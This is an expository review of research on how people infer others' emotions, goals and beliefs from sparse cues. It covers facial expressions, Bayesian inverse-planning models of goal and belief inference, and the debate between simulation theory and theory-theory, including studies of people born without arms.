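
People name the standard facial expressions very quickly. Murphy, Schmid Mast and colleagues mention a review of 30 studies in which judges who saw a face for under a second were nearly as accurate as those who saw it for much longer. But the faces in such experiments are usually posed, and the correct answer is the emotion the poser was trying to show. Someone who calls a posed scowl "angry" has recognised the convention for showing anger, which doesn't tell us whether angry people scowl.

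In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett (not the Barrett who ran the Berlin experiments) and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether facial expressions reveal emotions. They concluded that people do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than expected by chance. However, how people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals in the same situation, and the same expression can go with several emotions or with none. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

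Bayes' rule gives the probability that a scowling person is angry. Suppose that people scowl in 30% of the moments when they are angry and in 5% of the moments when they aren't, perhaps because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. If someone is angry a tenth of the time, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 40%, so an observer who reads it as anger will be wrong more often than right. In the middle of an argument, where the probability of anger might already be 50%, the same scowl raises it to about 86%. (The 5%, 10% and 50% are made up for illustration.) An observer in that argument would feel that she had read the anger in the face, though anger was already 50% likely before she saw the scowl.

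The dispute is therefore about how much the face contributes. Barrett and her colleagues accept that it contributes something, and defenders of reading expressions can reply that people outside a laboratory always see faces in some situation.

Thin-slice studies of emotion have the same difficulty. Carney's judges did well on negative emotion even after five seconds, but the study scored them against trained coders who had watched the same conversations and noted such things as physical signs of tension. A high score therefore meant that a judge agreed with the coders about how tense a student looked. If a student hid his misery well, both the judge and the coders would rate him as calm.

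### How much is stereotype?

A sceptic can argue from these weaknesses that much apparent mindreading is shared stereotype and convention. On this view, strangers agree because they grew up with the same ideas about what a warm or a dishonest person looks like. Researchers then compare these judgements with the opinions of students, supervisors or coders, who hold the same ideas, and treat a match as accuracy. Ambady and Rosenthal came close to doing this in 1993, when they cited the judges' agreement with one another as one sign that the judges were accurate.

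This could happen even with an outcome from outside the laboratory. Ambady and Rosenthal cite research that found people think baby-faced adults are more honest and warmer than average, and give them lighter sentences when they are guilty of a crime. A stranger could therefore predict the sentence from a few seconds of silent film without knowing whether the defendant was honest. Expectations can also come true, because someone whom everyone treats as charming for his looks has many chances to become charming.

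Lee Cronbach raised a statistical version of the problem in 1955, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such concerns held back the field for some time. When judges rate strangers on several traits and score points for coming close to the truth, a judge who knows that most people are more friendly than hostile can score well by giving everyone the same ratings, without looking at anybody. Carney's scoring avoids this problem because it compares ten people on one trait at a time, so a judge who rates them all the same earns no points. It doesn't rule out the use of stereotypes about kinds of people, such as women or people with glasses.

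Studies of lying and intelligence give us good replies to the sceptic. In a common type of lying experiment, the same person describes someone they like and someone they dislike, first honestly and then pretending the reverse. An honest-looking face appears in both the lies and the truths, so it can't help a judge tell them apart. Carney's study of intelligence is also difficult for the sceptic to explain, because it compared judgements with a test score rather than with someone's impression.

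Appearances are even less likely to explain the difference between the first and third minutes. The 30 students had the same faces, clothes and accents throughout, and a stereotype based on any of these would have been as useful in the first minute as in the third. Yet accuracy on extraversion rose from .02 to .42 with clips of the same length. The judges must have responded to something the students were doing by the third minute. Only about 27 judges saw each set of five-second clips, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but Carney and colleagues found the same pattern with 20-second clips.

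The sceptic could answer that this, too, is convention, since everybody knows that outgoing people are loud and lively. But a convention that is true of people is knowledge about them, and readers can use it as a prior. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* proposes that readers rely on such general knowledge most when they know little about the individual. The sceptic's argument would then explain how strangers manage to be moderately accurate after a few seconds. Similarity between the reader and the person read would also matter less, because an observer can learn that loud people tend to be outgoing without being loud, outgoing or able to feel shy.

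## How can a goal be worked out from a few movements?

Reading a goal from movement may take much less knowledge of people in particular than reading personality, where an observer has to learn from people that, for example, outgoing people tend to be loud. A person, a dog or a delivery robot trying to reach a door will usually take a short route to it. Inverse planning uses this regularity to calculate backward from what somebody did to their goal, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out what to do.

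The observer lists the goals that the agent might have. For each goal, she computes how likely a planner with that goal would be to take each step open to it. She then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's prior probability by P(actions | goal), the probability that an agent with that goal would have done what this one did. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the goals' new probabilities.

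The observer watching the two animals in the high grass had to judge for herself how well a chase would explain the movement. Inverse planning calculates this using a model of planning.

A perfect planner would make a bad model. It never takes a detour, so a single wrong turn would rule out the goal that the agent really had. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, let the planner make mistakes, but made costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

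P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the negative of the expected effort of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action next, so easier routes have higher values. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is 0, the agent picks at random, and when β is large, it nearly always picks the best action.

### An agent between two goals

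Suppose an agent stands on a line with goal A to its left and goal B to its right. Each step lowers the agent's utility by 1, β is 1, and the observer starts out thinking A and B are equally likely.

If the agent wants A and A is five steps away, stepping left leads to a total cost of 5. Stepping right costs 1 and leaves it six steps away, for a total of 7. The wrong step is worse by 2, and this would be true at any distance. The probability of a step to the left is therefore

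1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ .88

and the probability of a step to the right is .12. If the agent wants B, the two numbers swap. Once the agent has taken one step left, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | one step left) = (.88 × .5) / (.88 × .5 + .12 × .5) = .88,

so the observer is 88% sure of A. After a second step left she is 98% sure. Each step left multiplies the odds in favour of A by e², or about 7.4, and a step right divides them by the same amount. (This uses the shortest remaining distance as the cost. In the 2007 model, the agent expects to make more mistakes on the way, which would shift the figures a little.)

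Two steps are enough here only because the observer already knew or assumed so much, including that the agent is fairly competent. If β were 0, the agent would step left half the time whatever it wanted, and she would learn nothing from even a hundred steps. With β at .25, one step left would make her only 62% sure that its goal was to the left.

She also assumed an even prior. If she had thought at the start that A was only 10% likely, one step left would have raised that to 45% and a second to 86%.

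Most importantly, she considered only two goals. Suppose a third goal, C, lies further along the line behind A, and all three are equally likely at the start. After one step left, A and C are each 47% likely and B is 6% likely. More steps will rule out B, but she can't tell A from C until the agent reaches A and either stops or walks on. An observer who had never thought of C would be 88% sure of A after one step and 98% sure after two, even if the agent was heading for C all along.

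### Aliens in a maze

A line with two goals is too simple to show whether people do anything like this calculation, so Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used mazes in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. A small circle moved across a grid of 17 by 9 squares containing a wall and three goals, marked A, B and C. In some mazes the wall had a gap that the circle could go through. Sixteen people each watched 99 clips of the circle travelling part of the way. After each clip, they picked the goal they thought most likely and rated how likely the other two were in comparison.

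The researchers told people that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species and that each was heading for a goal, so they did not have to decide whether the circles had goals. The description gave them no reason to think the circles had human hands or feelings, although many people may have pictured something rather like a person anyway.

The experiments compared different ideas of what a goal is. The paper introduces them with a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. She may be heading for one place all along and moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have dropped off a letter and be rushing to her next errand. The first model gave the agent a single fixed goal and treated every deviation as noise, the second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed a stop (a "subgoal") before the final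 destination. Baker and colleagues also tried a rule of thumb with no memory, which assumes that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards.

The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation so that a model would not score higher just for having more adjustable settings.

| What the model assumes | Judging the goal as the path unfolds | Judging an earlier moment in hindsight | Predicting a path from a new start |
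|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| A goal that can change | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| Only the latest movement matters | .96 | .91 | .54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the circle goes straight to one place, and you can tell the goal from its heading without computing a plan. The rule and the model differ in mazes where the wall has a gap. Suppose the circle goes round the wall, although the gap was a shorter way to B. On the far side, its latest steps fit A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered that the circle hadn't taken the shortcut, while the rule of thumb rated the two about equal. When the circle then turned sharply towards B, people switched to B at once, but the model with one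 fixed goal still favoured A.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. A model that assumes one fixed goal has to give the same answer for every point on a path. People's answers varied from point to point, so that model fits them badly.

In the third experiment, 23 people saw an alien reach the same place from up to four starting points, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new one. They expected a stop on the way if the earlier paths had made a large detour, and more so if paths from different starting points had all passed through the same square. They did not expect a stop if a wall explained the bend in the path. This is sensible, because an observer who allows enough stops can explain any path perfectly. A Bayesian observer avoids this by giving complicated goals a lower prior,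 which only a large or repeated detour can overcome.

To address the concern that they had simply chosen whichever model of goals suited each experiment, the researchers also compared the models without using people's ratings. They calculated how well each model explained all the movements in an experiment taken together. In every experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' movements also fitted people's ratings best. People may therefore have worked out from the clips what kind of goals these aliens had. That would mean an observer can learn part of the prior while watching, although here the researchers had supplied the kinds of goal to choose from.

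The correlations measure how closely the models' judgements match people's, and are weak evidence of accuracy. The human ratings are also averages over about 16 people, which hide individual differences. But the correlations don't depend much on precise tuning. In the 2007 version, Baker and colleagues tried values of β from .25 to 4, and across that range the model with changing goals correlated between .91 and .98 with people's ratings in the first experiment.

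### Lunch from a truck that isn't there

The aliens could see the whole maze, so the model did not need to include their beliefs. This matches how Gergely and Csibra describe one-year-olds, who expect a shape to take the efficient path but don't consider what it knows. Adults also have to interpret the actions of people who are mistaken.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses a story about a hungry student. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to his campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

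Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food. He walked past the Korean truck, so he must have hoped for something better. He then turned away from the Lebanese truck and went back to the Korean one, so he wasn't hoping for Lebanese, which leaves Mexican. A rule that picks whichever object he moved towards could not give this answer, because the Mexican truck never appears on the screen. People also judged that he had believed the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot.

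To get it, the model needs to include what the student sees and what he believes. If B₀ is his belief at the start, P what he perceives, B₁ his belief afterwards, D his desires, S the situation and A his action, then

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what someone standing there would see, how seeing it would change his beliefs, and what he would then do given what he wants. The last of these, which comes first after the ∝ sign, is the noisy planner from the mazes. The others account for a person who can't see everything from where he stands.

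An observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, as a simple version of the calculation shows. Suppose looking behind the building takes the student four extra steps whatever he finds, and he would walk m extra steps to have Mexican rather than Korean food. He should go if the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by m, is more than 4. A student with a mild preference (m = 5) goes only if he is more than 80% sure. One who craves Mexican food (m = 40) goes if he thinks the chance is more than 10%. The same walk can therefore mean that he badly wants Mexican food but doubts the truck is there, or that he only mildly prefers it but is nearly certain the truck is there. An observer who learns how much he wants it also learns something about how sure he is, and vice versa.

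Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 versions of the story. The model's correlations with their average ratings were .91 for desires and .78 for beliefs. The researchers then removed parts of the model. In a version where the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations fell to .72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. In a version where walking takes no effort, they fell to .75 and .10. This second version is much worse at judging beliefs because a long walk no longer shows that the student expected to find anything at the end of it.

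Simple motion cues, such as how far the student moved towards each truck, predicted beliefs (.77) about as well as the full model did, but were worse at predicting desires (.62). These predictions required fitting ten separate weights to people's ratings, and they mostly fell into two clusters.

The high figure for desires mostly reflects differences between types of story. The 73 stories belong to seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, and once the researchers took type into account, the model's finer predictions about desires didn't help. Its finer predictions about beliefs helped a little. Baker and colleagues also dropped five of their original 78 stories, in which the student's behaviour didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent, so the study doesn't show how people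 read someone who is behaving foolishly.

A second experiment reversed the problem. People knew which of three food carts the agent liked best (A, then B, then C) and had to work out where the carts were from his movements. Carts A and B might be closed. In one clip the agent looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and comes back to eat at the north one. He can't have found A open in the north, or he would have stayed. If C were there, he would have checked everywhere else before settling for it. So B is in the north. If he had then seen C in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east, so A must be in the west, and closed. People overwhelmingly gave these locations, and so did the model. Over 19 clips, the model's judgements correlated .91 with people's. The correlation for motion cues was .61, this time with 48 fitted weights.

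The calculation treats an agent's behaviour as evidence about a part of the world that the observer can't see. It is slow, because finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues claim only that people judge as if they had gone through every combination of beliefs and desires, and leave open how the brain reaches those judgements.

### Wanting to and being able to

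The agents in these studies glide over a grid, but the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film push doors, corner each other and smash walls. A viewer who ignores these physical interactions will misread the triangles. For example, a shape that leans on a heavy object without moving it may be too weak to move it rather than unwilling.

To study this, Ying, Huang and colleagues built PHASE, a set of 500 short animations, in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026). Each animation shows two agents in a space with walls, movable circles and a coloured landmark in every corner. The agents differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. Each agent has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark, keeping it away from that landmark, or reaching the other agent. In one animation, the green agent is too large to get past a barrier, so the red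 agent brings a circle round to it and they carry the circle the rest of the way together.

Their model, SIMPLE, starts from a guess about both agents' goals, how each feels about the other's success, and how strong each of them is. It then runs the scene forward in a simulator that combines a planner with a physics engine, and compares the simulated paths with the real ones. The likelihood of a guess is

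exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed positions),

so here β sets how heavily a mismatch counts against the guess. There are far too many combinations to try them all. SIMPLE keeps 15 guesses at a time and revises them over six rounds, concentrating on stretches of film where a simulation went wrong.

The researchers showed 100 of the animations to 200 people, with 20 people rating each one. The simulator had assigned the agents' goals, so the researchers could check people's answers. On average, people identified an agent's goal correctly 78% of the time, while random guessing among the 36 options would be right about 3% of the time. They correctly judged whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89% of the time. SIMPLE's judgements correlated .82 with people's for goals and .78 for relations. The correlations were below .6 for all the alternatives, which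 were a neural network trained on PHASE videos (SocialGNN), a vision-language model from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and an inverse planner without physics that recorded only facts such as whether an agent was touching a circle.

The planner without physics was good at recognising when two agents were acting independently, but it got only 35% of the goals right in those scenes. SocialGNN got none of the relations right in competing scenes, where two agents pull the same circle towards different landmarks and all three move together, much as if the agents were carrying it together. SIMPLE avoids this mistake because its simulation of two agents with a shared destination would not produce the jerking back and forth seen when they compete. Still, SIMPLE did worst on competing scenes, identifying 59% of the goals compared with 76% for people. It often mistook an agent that wanted the circle for itself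 for one that was only obstructing the other.

In the other types of scene, SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. But with 100 test videos divided among four types, only a large difference would have been significant.

SIMPLE also had a big advantage over a person who has never seen these trapezoids. Ying and colleagues appear to have made the animations with the same kind of simulator that SIMPLE runs, so the model already included how these agents plan and how their world works. They write that SIMPLE needs no training, though its first guesses about strength come from a small network trained on PHASE videos. To check that the animations weren't peculiar to the simulator, the researchers had three people steer the agents by keyboard. Viewers rated the two kinds of video about equally human-like (4.06 and 3.98 out of 5), and their most common answers were right over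 90% of the time for both. That is good evidence that the simulated behaviour looks natural to people, but it doesn't show how well SIMPLE would do on behaviour from a planner it didn't already contain.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people probably don't run many simulations per scene when they recognise a chase in a moment. They suggest that a fast network could learn to imitate the results of the slow calculation, and that in many cases people may rely on simple rules without simulating anything.

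### From what someone wanted to what they will feel

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) noted in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* that researchers had done much less to model how observers understand emotions than how they understand other mental states. One approach starts from the idea that people's feelings depend on how an event compares with what they wanted and expected. An observer who has worked out someone's wants and expectations could then predict the feeling.

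Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, tried this with a British game show, *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of $100,000. If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Real contestants split about half the time, although a player who cared only about money would always steal.

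The model first applies inverse planning to a single choice. It assumes that a player cares to some degree about money, about not getting more than a fair share, and about not getting less. He also cares what the audience will conclude about him on each of these points, so he must imagine how viewers will work out his motives from his choice. The model of his planning therefore includes a small model of their inverse planning. People who saw only that a player had split judged him less keen on money, and less bothered about getting an unfairly small share, than a player who had stolen. The model's inferences were similar.

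It then computes what Houlihan and colleagues call appraisals, which are how much the player values the outcome, how far it differs from what he expected, and how it compares with what would have happened if he or the other player had chosen differently. To simplify the model's scale to plain dollars, suppose Arthur splits and thinks there is a 70% chance that Bella will too, so he expects $35,000. If she splits, he gets $15,000 more than that, and he would have had nothing if she had stolen. People in the study expected him to feel joy, relief and gratitude. If she steals, he gets $35,000 less than he expected. He has no financial reason to regret splitting, since both players get nothing if both steal. But Bella now has $100,000 that he might have shared, and people expected him to feel disappointment, envy and contempt.

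The last stage turns appraisals into words for emotions. Houlihan and colleagues fitted the link between 19 appraisals and 20 emotions to predictions made by 554 people, instead of defining emotions such as guilt or relief themselves. When they removed parts of the model, they found that predicting guilt depends on inferring why someone acted as he did. People expect different amounts of guilt from a man who stole out of greed and one who stole for fear of being left with nothing, even though both won the same money. Predicting embarrassment and envy depends on the appraisals that concern other people. Wanting money was not enough to explain people's predictions, and social motives mattered for nearly every emotion.

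An earlier model by Ong and others, which Houlihan and colleagues discuss, predicted eight emotions about a lottery from three numbers: the amount won, how far it differed from what the player expected, and the size of that difference regardless of direction. But a lottery player makes no decisions and cannot betray anyone, so the model makes the same prediction for everyone who wins the same amount.

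Houlihan and colleagues modeled what people expect others to feel, but did not check whether those expectations are right. People watching a game show might all be wrong about how much a winner enjoys his winnings. Houlihan and colleagues mention an experiment by other researchers that comes closer to testing accuracy. A simple program chose among 14 emotions for each of about 6,000 events in people's lives and matched the person's own report 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But it started from 25 human ratings of each event, on questions such as whether the person had got what they wanted, so people had already done most of the mindreading.

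### Which parts would a stranger to humanity have?

Much of this reasoning doesn't depend on being human. Bayes' rule and physics are the same for every observer. Any agent with goals and limited resources will tend to avoid wasted effort, and any agent that can't see through walls will sometimes go and look behind them. People extended these expectations to circles they believed were aliens, and infants extend them to a circle jumping over a block. An observer that shares only our general design as a planner could use them to infer a good deal about an agent's goals in a maze.

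Every planner has action costs, but their size depends on the body. In the mazes, the researchers set the cost of a straight step at 1 and a diagonal one at √2. For a person, climbing stairs takes more effort than walking on level ground, and still more with a bad knee. An observer with a similar body may know this without being told, but such facts can also be estimated from behavior. SIMPLE treats an agent's strength as one more unknown and estimates it from how the agent moves things. An observer with a different body could perhaps learn how hard stairs are for people in the same way, by noticing how far they will walk to find a lift.

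The list of likely goals is much more specific to humans than the assumption of efficiency. Researchers gave every model here its list: three letters, three trucks or 36 combinations of objects and landmarks. Outside a laboratory, observers have to supply their own. A person watching a man cross a car park immediately thinks that he might be going to his car, looking for a toilet or avoiding someone. An observer without that list could assume the man was perfectly efficient and still not know his goal.

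People also make errors in patterns specific to them, whereas the formula with β allows only random errors, which become rarer as they become more costly. For example, a man who moved house last week might drive home from work on Friday towards his old address, out of habit. With β at 1 and a cost of 1 per block, ten blocks in that direction multiply the odds that he wants to go there by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A friend who knows about habits would recognise the mistake. Adding habit to the model would fix this case, but an observer would then have to decide how much of what people do is habit. There is a mathematical proof that behaviour alone can't determine how much of it comes from goals and how much from flaws in the planner.

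The link between events and emotions is the most specific of all. Any planner with expectations can find that things have gone worse than expected, so a machine could register the gap between $35,000 and nothing. It would still lack the facts that people call this disappointment and that it hurts more when the person opposite gets the money. Houlihan and colleagues had to take the dislike of unfairness from economists' studies of human choices, and the meanings of the emotion words from hundreds of human judgements. The program used these facts as data without having the feelings itself, so it needed people to supply them but did not need to be like people.

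None of this settles how humans infer goals, since Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that their model is compatible with both simulation and theory. An observer might apply a tacit theory that agents act efficiently, or might run her own planning in reverse and ask what she would have wanted if she had moved like that. To tell the two apart, they propose measuring how observers themselves plan in a given maze, including their flaws, and then checking whether the same flaws appear when they interpret someone else's movements.

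## Do people read others by running their own minds?

The question that Baker and colleagues left open has divided philosophers since 1986, when Gordon set out his version of simulation theory. Goldman defended a similar version in 1989.

### Deciding on someone else's behalf

Stich and Nichols, who reject the proposal, describe how it would work. Normally a person's beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which chooses an action and passes the decision to the systems that move the body. To predict what another person will do, the observer takes her own decision-making system "off-line", disconnecting it from her muscles. She feeds it pretend versions of the beliefs and desires she thinks the other person has. Instead of acting on its decision, she treats it as a prediction of what he will do. All of this may happen unconsciously, and she may notice only the prediction.

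She can use the same procedure on herself. To find out what she would do about a burglar in the basement (Gordon's example), she pretends to believe there is one and sees what she decides.

The prediction will usually be right if her decision-making works like the other person's and her pretend beliefs and desires are close to his real ones. She doesn't need to know how either person's decision-making works, just as someone can test a model plane in a wind tunnel without knowing why it stalls.

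To explain an action, a person works in the other direction, looking for pretend beliefs and desires that would make her do the same. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant speaks to her in a foreign language. He may speak no other language and want to ask her something, or he may want to impress her or make her laugh. Each of these leads to the same decision, so she can't choose among them by simulation. If she knows he is dour, she can rule out the joke. To choose among the rest, Goldman thinks she assumes the stranger is psychologically like her and attributes the beliefs that would be natural for her. In Gordon's version, the "principle of least pretending", she departs from her own view of the world only as far as the stranger's behaviour forces her to.

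On this view, the observer plans and has goals herself, so she already has the planner and the list of likely goals that researchers had to build into their inverse-planning programs. Goldman adds that she will assume the other person shares her basic likings for food, love and warmth unless she has information to the contrary. This would let her read someone like herself from very little evidence, but she would be wrong about anyone with different likings until she learned better from his behaviour.

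### The case for a stored theory

Stich and Nichols defend theory-theory, but they use "theory" broadly, to cover information held in a neural network's connections as well as information in the form of rules. On this definition, the dispute is whether an observer uses stored information about how people behave or the same mental processes that make her own decisions.

Goldman objects that nobody has written this theory down, and that the few laws philosophers have suggested are mostly vague or false. Stich and Nichols reply that linguists had worked for three decades without producing a good grammar of a single language, yet speakers must have some stored knowledge of grammar, since nobody can judge a sentence by simulating it. Goldman also doubts that every child could construct the same theory of mind by the age of four to six. Stich and Nichols again point to grammar, which children seem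 to acquire even faster, and children in the same community end up with much the same grammar.

Gordon also argues that his view is simpler, because a mind that already has a decision-making system doesn't need a second copy of that system's rules in the form of a theory. But the mind would need extra machinery to take the system off-line, feed it pretend inputs and interpret the results as predictions about somebody else. Theory-theory needs no comparable addition, because people must already have some way of applying stored information to physical objects, which have no decisions to simulate. Stich and Nichols conclude that neither side can claim much of an advantage in simplicity until somebody builds working models to compare.

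Introspection seems to favour simulation, since chess players report picturing the board from the opponent's side and most people have had the sense of putting themselves in another person's place. But imagining something vividly doesn't show that a person is simulating anything in Gordon's sense. Someone asked how many windows her house has will probably imagine walking from room to room and counting, yet she must be drawing on stored knowledge of the house.

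Jerry Fodor pointed out to Stich and Nichols that the simulation and theory accounts can both be true. People may make their own decisions by applying a stored theory of how to decide. If so, someone who ran that system off-line to predict a friend's decision would be both simulating the friend and using a theory. Stich and Nichols say this would count as a win for the simulation account.

### Mistakes as evidence

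If people use their own minds to model others, their mistakes should reflect it. Young children often seem to assume that others know what they know. In a puppet experiment by Wimmer and Perner, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to the cupboard while he is out. Five-year-olds say Maxi will look in the box, but children of three to four say he will look in the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Gordon argues that we should expect this mistake from a child who cannot yet use pretend beliefs in her own decision-making.

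Stich and Nichols object that the child doesn't want the chocolate herself, so on Gordon's account she must already be able to pretend to have Maxi's desire, though not his belief. Simulation theory is compatible with that stage but gives no reason to expect it. A child with a half-learned theory would make the same mistake if she understood that people act on their beliefs but not how they get those beliefs, and so assumed that everybody believes what is true.

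They also describe experiments in which children err in the opposite direction. Wimmer and colleagues (1988) sat two children on either side of a closed box and let one of them look inside, or whispered to her what it contained. Children who had looked said they knew what was in the box. But when the other child had looked, most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds said she did not know. In a follow-up experiment, children quite often denied that the other child knew even when they agreed she had looked.

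Four-year-olds had similar trouble with inference. A child and another person saw that a container held only chocolate nuts, then heard that the experimenter had moved one of the things in it to a bag. The four-year-olds worked out that the bag held a chocolate nut, but most said that the other person, who had seen and heard the same things, did not know this. If they had applied their own reasoning to the other person's evidence, they would have got this right. They seem instead to have used an incomplete rule, that people know what they have seen. This is good evidence against simulation as an account of how young children judge what others know. It has less bearing on how they predict what others will decide, which was the main subject of Gordon's theory.

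Adults project their own views onto others too. Ross, Greene and House (1977), who named this the false consensus effect, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that about 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated that about a third would. The obvious explanation is that each student used their own reaction to predict everyone else's.

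The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that this can be perfectly sensible. A student who has no idea how many others would wear the board has one piece of evidence, which is his own choice. If he starts out thinking that every percentage is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

as his best estimate of the share who would agree if he agrees himself, and 1/3 if he refuses. Both are close to what the students said. He can do this calculation without simulating anyone, by treating himself as a sample of one. Projection becomes an error when better evidence is available and people neglect it. Krueger and Clement (1994) found that people do neglect it, since they went on giving their own answers more weight than those of other people even when they knew what others had answered.

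People also find it hard to set aside what they know. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythm of famous songs on a table and expected listeners to recognise about half of them, but listeners recognised about one in forty. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, and apparently could not imagine the taps without it. This fits the idea that they were simulating the listeners but failed to leave out their own knowledge of the tune. It also fits the idea that they were using a theory of other minds, and assumed that others knew what they knew because they had nothing better to go on. This kind of projection therefore can't decide between the two accounts on its own.

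Stich and Nichols propose a different test. If people use their own minds as the model, they should correctly predict even quirks of human psychology that they have never heard of, because the model has the same quirks. If they use a theory, they will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out. They give three examples of quirks that people miss:

- Shoppers in a mall compared several identical garments, such as nightgowns or pantyhose, and strongly preferred those on the right. Few people predict this, and the shoppers denied that position had influenced them.
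- Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets and later received an offer to sell them back. Those who had simply been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. When Stich asked large classes of students what they would do, almost nobody predicted a difference like this.
- Some people learned from a test that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then learned that the test was a sham. They went on believing in their talent, and so did observers who had watched the whole procedure.

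A simulation theorist can answer that these predictors used the right mental process on the wrong inputs. A student reading about a lottery does not have a ticket he chose himself, and someone imagining a row of pantyhose is not looking along it from left to right. This reply is fair, since simulation is only supposed to give good predictions from good pretend inputs. But it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender could blame the inputs for any wrong prediction. It also suggests that simulation will be least reliable when the observer knows little about the other person's situation, which is usual when cues are sparse.

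### Observers without the limb

A cleaner test is to find observers who lack the part they would need for simulation. This is possible for a different kind of simulation, that of movements rather than decisions. After finding the grasping cells in macaques, Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma proposed that people understand an action by covertly imitating it. In their account, the brain turns the sight of a hand movement into the commands that would produce it, and the observer recognises the action because she knows what she does when she issues those commands.

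Studies of experts seem to support this. According to Scientific American's *Basketball players beat sportswriters in this prediction game*, researchers in Rome found that professional players watching film of free throws were nearly twice as good as sportswriters at predicting whether the ball would go in. But players have also seen many shots from close up and have good reason to watch the shooter's hands, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from their own shooting experience.

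People born without arms have never moved a hand, and their brains seem to have no motor area for the missing limbs, because the areas for neighbouring body parts have taken over the space. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments on people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variability, the participants perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people.

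One experiment measured how much of an action people needed to see. An actress mimed 20 familiar activities, such as playing the guitar. Participants watched the first third of a second of each clip, then slightly longer versions up to about two and a half seconds, and said each time what she was doing. All five people without typical arms did as well as the comparison group.

The same participants also showed an effect that researchers had taken to be a sign of motor simulation. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it is, but not if the arm would have to bend awkwardly to get there. The usual explanation was that viewers anticipate the movement with their own motor system, which respects the limits of their joints. The participants without arms made the same error, with the same exception. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports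 a similar finding about one man born without arms. When he judged whether drawings showed left or right hands, he responded more slowly to hands in positions that would be awkward to adopt, as other people do, so he had evidently learned which positions are awkward without ever having arms.

Critics could answer that someone who grows up without arms may develop an unusually good visual system to compensate. Patients who lose motor abilities as adults have less opportunity to compensate in this way. Over three years, one such patient, J.R., lost the ability to carry out actions as the motor areas of his brain wasted away, but he still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as the comparison group. Some other patients with damage to motor areas have trouble recognising actions, though their damage usually extends to other regions and often impairs attention or vision.

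### When an arm is three dots

The people in these videos were fully visible, so a viewer could recognise their movements by sight alone. Simulation might matter more when there is less to see. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) tested this with point-light films, which show an actor only as twelve dots at the main joints, including the shoulder, elbow and wrist of each arm. Half of the 40 films showed arm actions, such as fishing or playing the violin, and half showed actions that depend on the legs, such as walking backwards or moonwalking. In a preliminary test, typical viewers named 88% of the arm actions, but only 8% when the researchers removed the elbow and wrist dots.

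In 2016, the results for point-light films were mixed. Relative to the comparison group, three of the five participants without arms did worse with arm actions than with leg actions, while the other two did slightly better. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone was enough even for such sparse films. A later reanalysis showed that about 30% of typical people have a bigger advantage for arm actions than those two participants did, which made them weaker counterexamples. The researchers therefore tested three more people and changed their conclusion.

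| Actions named correctly, out of 20 | Arm actions, dots | Leg actions, dots | The same arm actions, full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People born without typical arms | 10 | 18 | 19.9 |
| Comparison group | 14 | 17 | 19.5 |

(The figures for dots are medians and leave out one participant, who was born without arms or legs. She did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. The figures for video are means.)

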